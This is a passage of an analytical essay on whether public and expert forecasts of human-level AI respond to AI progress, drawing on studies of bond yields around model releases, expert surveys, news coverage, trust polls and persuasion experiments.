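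If this pattern is real, investors distinguished between releases, which no poll has shown the public doing. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single release date. That matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could also have moved bond prices. But the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of these companies, mostly moved around releases as it did around random dates. It would be odd if investors learned a lot from a release about the future of the economy but little about Nvidia, although share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest effect.

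The direction of the change is harder to explain. If nearer transformative AI should raise yields, good news about AI appears to have made investors expect transformative AI less. A simple model that Andrews and Farboodi fitted to the data implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It is hard to believe that investors repeatedly drew either conclusion from improvements in AI.

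Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations in which investors do expect faster growth. AI could shift wealth towards owners of shares, leaving the people who buy safe bonds worse off and more eager to save. It could enrich wealthy households, who save more of what they gain. Or faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default showed little sign of this. Nobody can tell from the data which explanation is right, so nobody can convert the fall in yields into a date for human-level AI.

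The split into good and bad news also has a weakness. The forecast on a different Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. It rose slightly on average even around the 13 "bad" releases. Those releases may have been milder good news, which would explain why yields didn't rise around them.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Daniel Björkegren, 2025) follows up an earlier version of the study by comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Investors' expectations about when AI will arrive can't easily explain the opposite reactions, because a strong open model is as much a sign of progress as a strong closed one. Their expectations about who will profit from AI might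 explain the difference.

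## How a few informed people could move the public forecast

Few people follow AI research, so even if they all revise their forecasts correctly, they have little direct effect on a poll's average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people expect human-level AI in 2060 on average, and 30 of them follow the research. If a run of strong results moves those 30 from 2060 to 2035, the mean falls by 30 × 25 / 1,000 = 0.75 years, or nine months.

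How far the median moves depends on the other 970 people's dates. If they all say 2060, it doesn't move at all. If their dates lie evenly between 2030 and 2090, it moves by about 11 months. If the 30 had chosen 2027 instead of 2035, the median would move no further, because it depends only on how many dates cross it, but the mean would fall by about a year.

Pollsters would probably miss a change this small. If the predicted dates are spread evenly across 60 years, the means of two random samples of 1,000 people typically differ by about nine months by chance. Many polls also offer only ranges such as "11 to 15 years", and a median that moves by a few months usually stays in the same range.

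The 30 move the median much more if other people believe them. If everyone else moves a quarter of the way towards 2035, the median moves by at least six years, though none of those who moved has looked at a benchmark. If each of the 30 completely persuades 16 others, 510 people say 2035, and the median becomes 2035. So a public median can track progress only if a large part of the public learns about it directly, or if many people believe the few who do.

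### Deference as a fourth route

The second possibility is the main objection to the three-route argument. Most people learn about most subjects from others. Hardly anyone has checked that the Earth goes round the Sun, but few people would call that belief uninformed. Someone who has never heard of a benchmark could take a date for human-level AI from a newspaper or from a sister who writes software. If the sister would have given a later date had AI progressed more slowly, their forecast tracks progress as well as hers does.

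The sister must have used one of the three routes herself, but that matters little because a few informed people can guide many others. Millions of people know when to carry an umbrella because a few thousand meteorologists study the atmosphere.

People can learn which weather forecasters to believe because they find out the next day whether it rained. But human-level AI can arrive only once, and until it does, people have to judge sources by something other than their record of predicting its arrival.

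Deference therefore works only if the source's own forecast tracks progress and reaches listeners without losing the part that depends on progress. Listeners must also be able to tell good sources from bad ones, or they will follow a confident person who would have given the same date in any decade.

### Company leaders, experts and the public

In 2025, someone looking for an authority on AI timelines could have found very different dates. Murphy and colleagues compared the answers from LEAP's first three waves with public statements by the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI had said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any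 single human by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

LEAP's experts expected slower progress than most of these leaders did, and the public expected even slower progress. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or cars, while the public gave 43%. The median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, whereas Amodei had said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

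The comparison with the leaders is less exact than the one between experts and the public. LEAP's panellists all answered the same questions, whereas the leaders chose what to predict, when to predict it and how to word it. Murphy and colleagues had only a handful of quotations to compare with the survey medians.

Company leaders see results before anyone else, so their forecasts could track progress very well. They also have a reason to predict rapid progress at any time, because such predictions attract investors and staff. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a given forecast reflects inside knowledge or this incentive. Leaders with inside knowledge also disagree with each other. Musk's deadline for AI to surpass any single human passed a year ago, while Hassabis's range runs to 2035.

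Choosing an expert by profession would not have helped. LEAP compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings of groups and questions. Only 32 of the differences (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals differed much more. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A person who relied on one expert's forecast would therefore have learned rather little about what the field as a whole expected.

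Experts as a group are a better source because their forecasts have responded to progress, though sometimes late. But listeners can follow the group's view only if someone reports it correctly.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey had instead asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress up to then.

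The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% to choose it if it was not. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. This is the forecaster's best answer because the institute scores answers by their squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20% for the same beliefs.

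Under the same assumptions, the reverse calculation implies that someone whose best answer is 23% thinks rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. This is more troubling because it weakens any comparison between LEAP's 23% and forecasts that people gave as ordinary probabilities, such as the 10% that Walsh's experts assigned to HLMI by 2035.

Many respondents probably never made such a calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were predicting. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question. For people who did that, an answer of 23% means a 23% chance. Nobody knows how many there were, so titotal thinks the results of this question will always need a caveat.

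The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP's panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote of the panel gives them a result to score forecasts against. They also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn forecaster's private opinion from what the forecaster expects other experts to conclude. titotal accepted that some questions must be scoreable but wanted the institute to ask for people's own probabilities as well.

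A commenter under the same post objected to the scenarios too. Even the "slow" one includes the dishwasher-loading robots, and Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no slower scenario to choose. A report co-author replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

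Experts still rank above the public, since that ranking rests on many other questions. But this case shows how easily a forecast can change when people report it. The researchers themselves misdescribed the result before any journalist repeated it.

### What news coverage passes on

Most people would have to get experts' forecasts from the news. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

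A program then labelled the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described. Sentences that quoted or reported somebody became more common after the launch, as did sentences about people in charge of companies or countries. Readers were therefore hearing more from people who might know something, which is necessary for deferring to them.

The content of the message is less encouraging. The share of sentences about warnings tripled. Two people also read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Vague threats roughly doubled, and they give readers no date to adopt and no way to tell whether the expert behind them has changed their mind.

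Readers of different newspapers also got different messages about the same events. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) covers 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months, 273 from before the launch and 1,409 from after. The study's "anxiety index", which combines features such as words about the future, negative scenarios and headlines with AI as the grammatical subject, rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. The index is a rough measure because its components are only weakly correlated, but AI progress can't explain the gap, since it was the same for both sets of readers.

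Over a longer period, the language news articles use about the future has barely differed from one release to another. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Between 2018 and 2024, their tone became slightly more negative, while their language about the future became more positive. However, Paluch found no reliable change in the balance of positive and negative language about the future in the months before and after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The search may have hidden part of a real effect, because it used the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and would miss articles that mentioned only ChatGPT.

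Journalists don't simply repeat what companies tell them. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found their coverage more critical than earlier accounts of media hype had suggested. But scepticism, like enthusiasm, doesn't help a forecaster if journalists would express it equally whether progress was fast or slow.

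None of these researchers counted how often an article gave a date for human-level AI, or checked whether the date was right. The best evidence on what reaches the public comes from a survey about AI with subjective experience, rather than human-level AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 377 members of the public guessed the year by which the median AI researcher gave such systems a 50% chance of existing. Their median guess was 2035, while the researchers' actual median was 2050.

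The mean of the public's guesses was almost 2076, presumably because some people named very late years. So the public thought researchers expected such systems either 15 years sooner than they did or 26 years later, depending on which average one uses. Another 385 people guessed the probability that researchers gave for 2034. Their median guess was 50%, twice the true figure, though many may have had no idea.

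The public's median date was 2050. It should have been close to 2035 if people had adopted the date they thought researchers would give. They may have thought that AI researchers know little about feelings. If so, they might defer to researchers more readily about whether a machine can do a job. Still, most people didn't know the researchers' forecast and didn't adopt the one they imagined.

### Whom people believe about AI

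*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's poll of 2,000 American adults, found that people most often got information about AI from social media, traditional news media and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, they most trusted university AI researchers, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the poll.

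Readers can reasonably trust university researchers, but they may not hear much from them. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which ten scholars received 70% of the attention journalists gave AI researchers. Experts from industry also had an advantage over academics.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer. The low scorers had the most to gain from a good source but were the least selective about company sources, trusting company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

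Knowledgeable friends are harder to identify than one might expect. The poll asked whether AI that performs as well as skilled experts across many tasks would be developed or whether something would prevent it. Only 8% of high scorers on the 16-item test expected something to prevent it, compared with 26% of low scorers. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert answered about the same as low scorers, with 25% expecting something to prevent it. A friend's confidence therefore looks like a poor guide to what the friend knows, although some of the test items are debatable, such as whether AI can already act to avoid being shut down.

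The public has little trust in the leaders of AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters doubt that the heads of AI companies will put society's interests first. Voters can distrust leaders' motives without doubting their forecasts. Someone who thinks Altman careless could still believe that AGI is close, and perhaps be more alarmed by it. But a listener who suspects that leaders talk up AI to raise money should discount their predicted dates, and would then also discount a sincere warning based on a result that only the company has seen.

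Politicians reach more people than any researcher, and in 2026 President Trump sent conflicting signals about AI. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Twenty days later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The statements don't strictly contradict, since a person can expect superintelligence soon and think it harmless, and neither included a date for its arrival. But a supporter wondering whether powerful AI was near would have heard a dismissal in September and a reason to take it seriously in October, although AI had not changed nearly that much in between.

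Americans seem to have begun to take their views of AI from their parties. In October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI posed a large risk to society, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) still described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised advanced democracies. By September, YouGov found a 24-point gap between the two parties on whether the risks were very serious.

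The wording differed, which may explain some of that gap. YouGov also ran its poll within a week of Trump's "hoax" remark, but without a poll from just before it, nobody can tell whether the remark had any effect. If party loyalty did open the gap, many people defer on AI to sources whose views depend on much besides progress.

### Experiments that gave people a forecast

Surveys can show whom people trust, but measuring how far a trusted forecast moves them takes an experiment. In the closest experiment to this, by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, groups of Americans read about experts who predicted that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, while a control group read no date. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

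According to UC Merced, people who had read about recent AI models predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the experiment did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. The university's summary doesn't give the difference in years. The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) covers concern and policy, not dates. Taken together, the three texts used in the experiment made people more concerned about unemployment.

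Rough arithmetic suggests that people gave little weight to the date they read. If they had moved their answers a tenth of the way towards it, the 2026 and 2060 groups would have been 3.4 years apart. The experiment had 2,440 participants, or about 610 per group. If their answers varied as widely as those in the made-up population of 1,000, chance would typically produce a gap of about one year. Menon and Zhang would therefore probably have noticed a 3.4-year difference, unless they recorded dates only in broad ranges.

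Readers may have been sensible to ignore the text. In March 2024, a date of 2026 meant that machines would threaten a wide range of jobs within about two years, and a reader who found that absurd had more reason to doubt the text than to change their mind. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because it seemed more believable. One paragraph from a stranger is also a weak test of deference, because people normally defer to sources they have chosen and hear from repeatedly.

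Bryson Gillette accidentally ran a similar test in its poll. Respondents read in the description of superhuman AI that many AI researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents expected so quick a transition. Because they all read the same description, the poll can't show whether that sentence changed anyone's forecast, but it didn't persuade most of them.

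People sometimes accept what experts tell them about AI. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave some of their American and German respondents scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs. Those respondents became less worried, though the effect depended on their prior beliefs. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's dangers. Accounts of future catastrophes raised concern, but present harms such as bias and disinformation worried people more. Neither experiment measured people's predictions about AI timelines.

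No one appears to have published an experiment that told people about AI researchers' dates for HLMI, or about recent progress, and reported how many years they moved their own dates. Researchers could run one cheaply. They could show one group METR's current doubling time and another the slower long-run figure, both true, and ask everyone for a date that day and again a month later. If the two groups gave the same dates, people would be ignoring the rate of progress they were shown.
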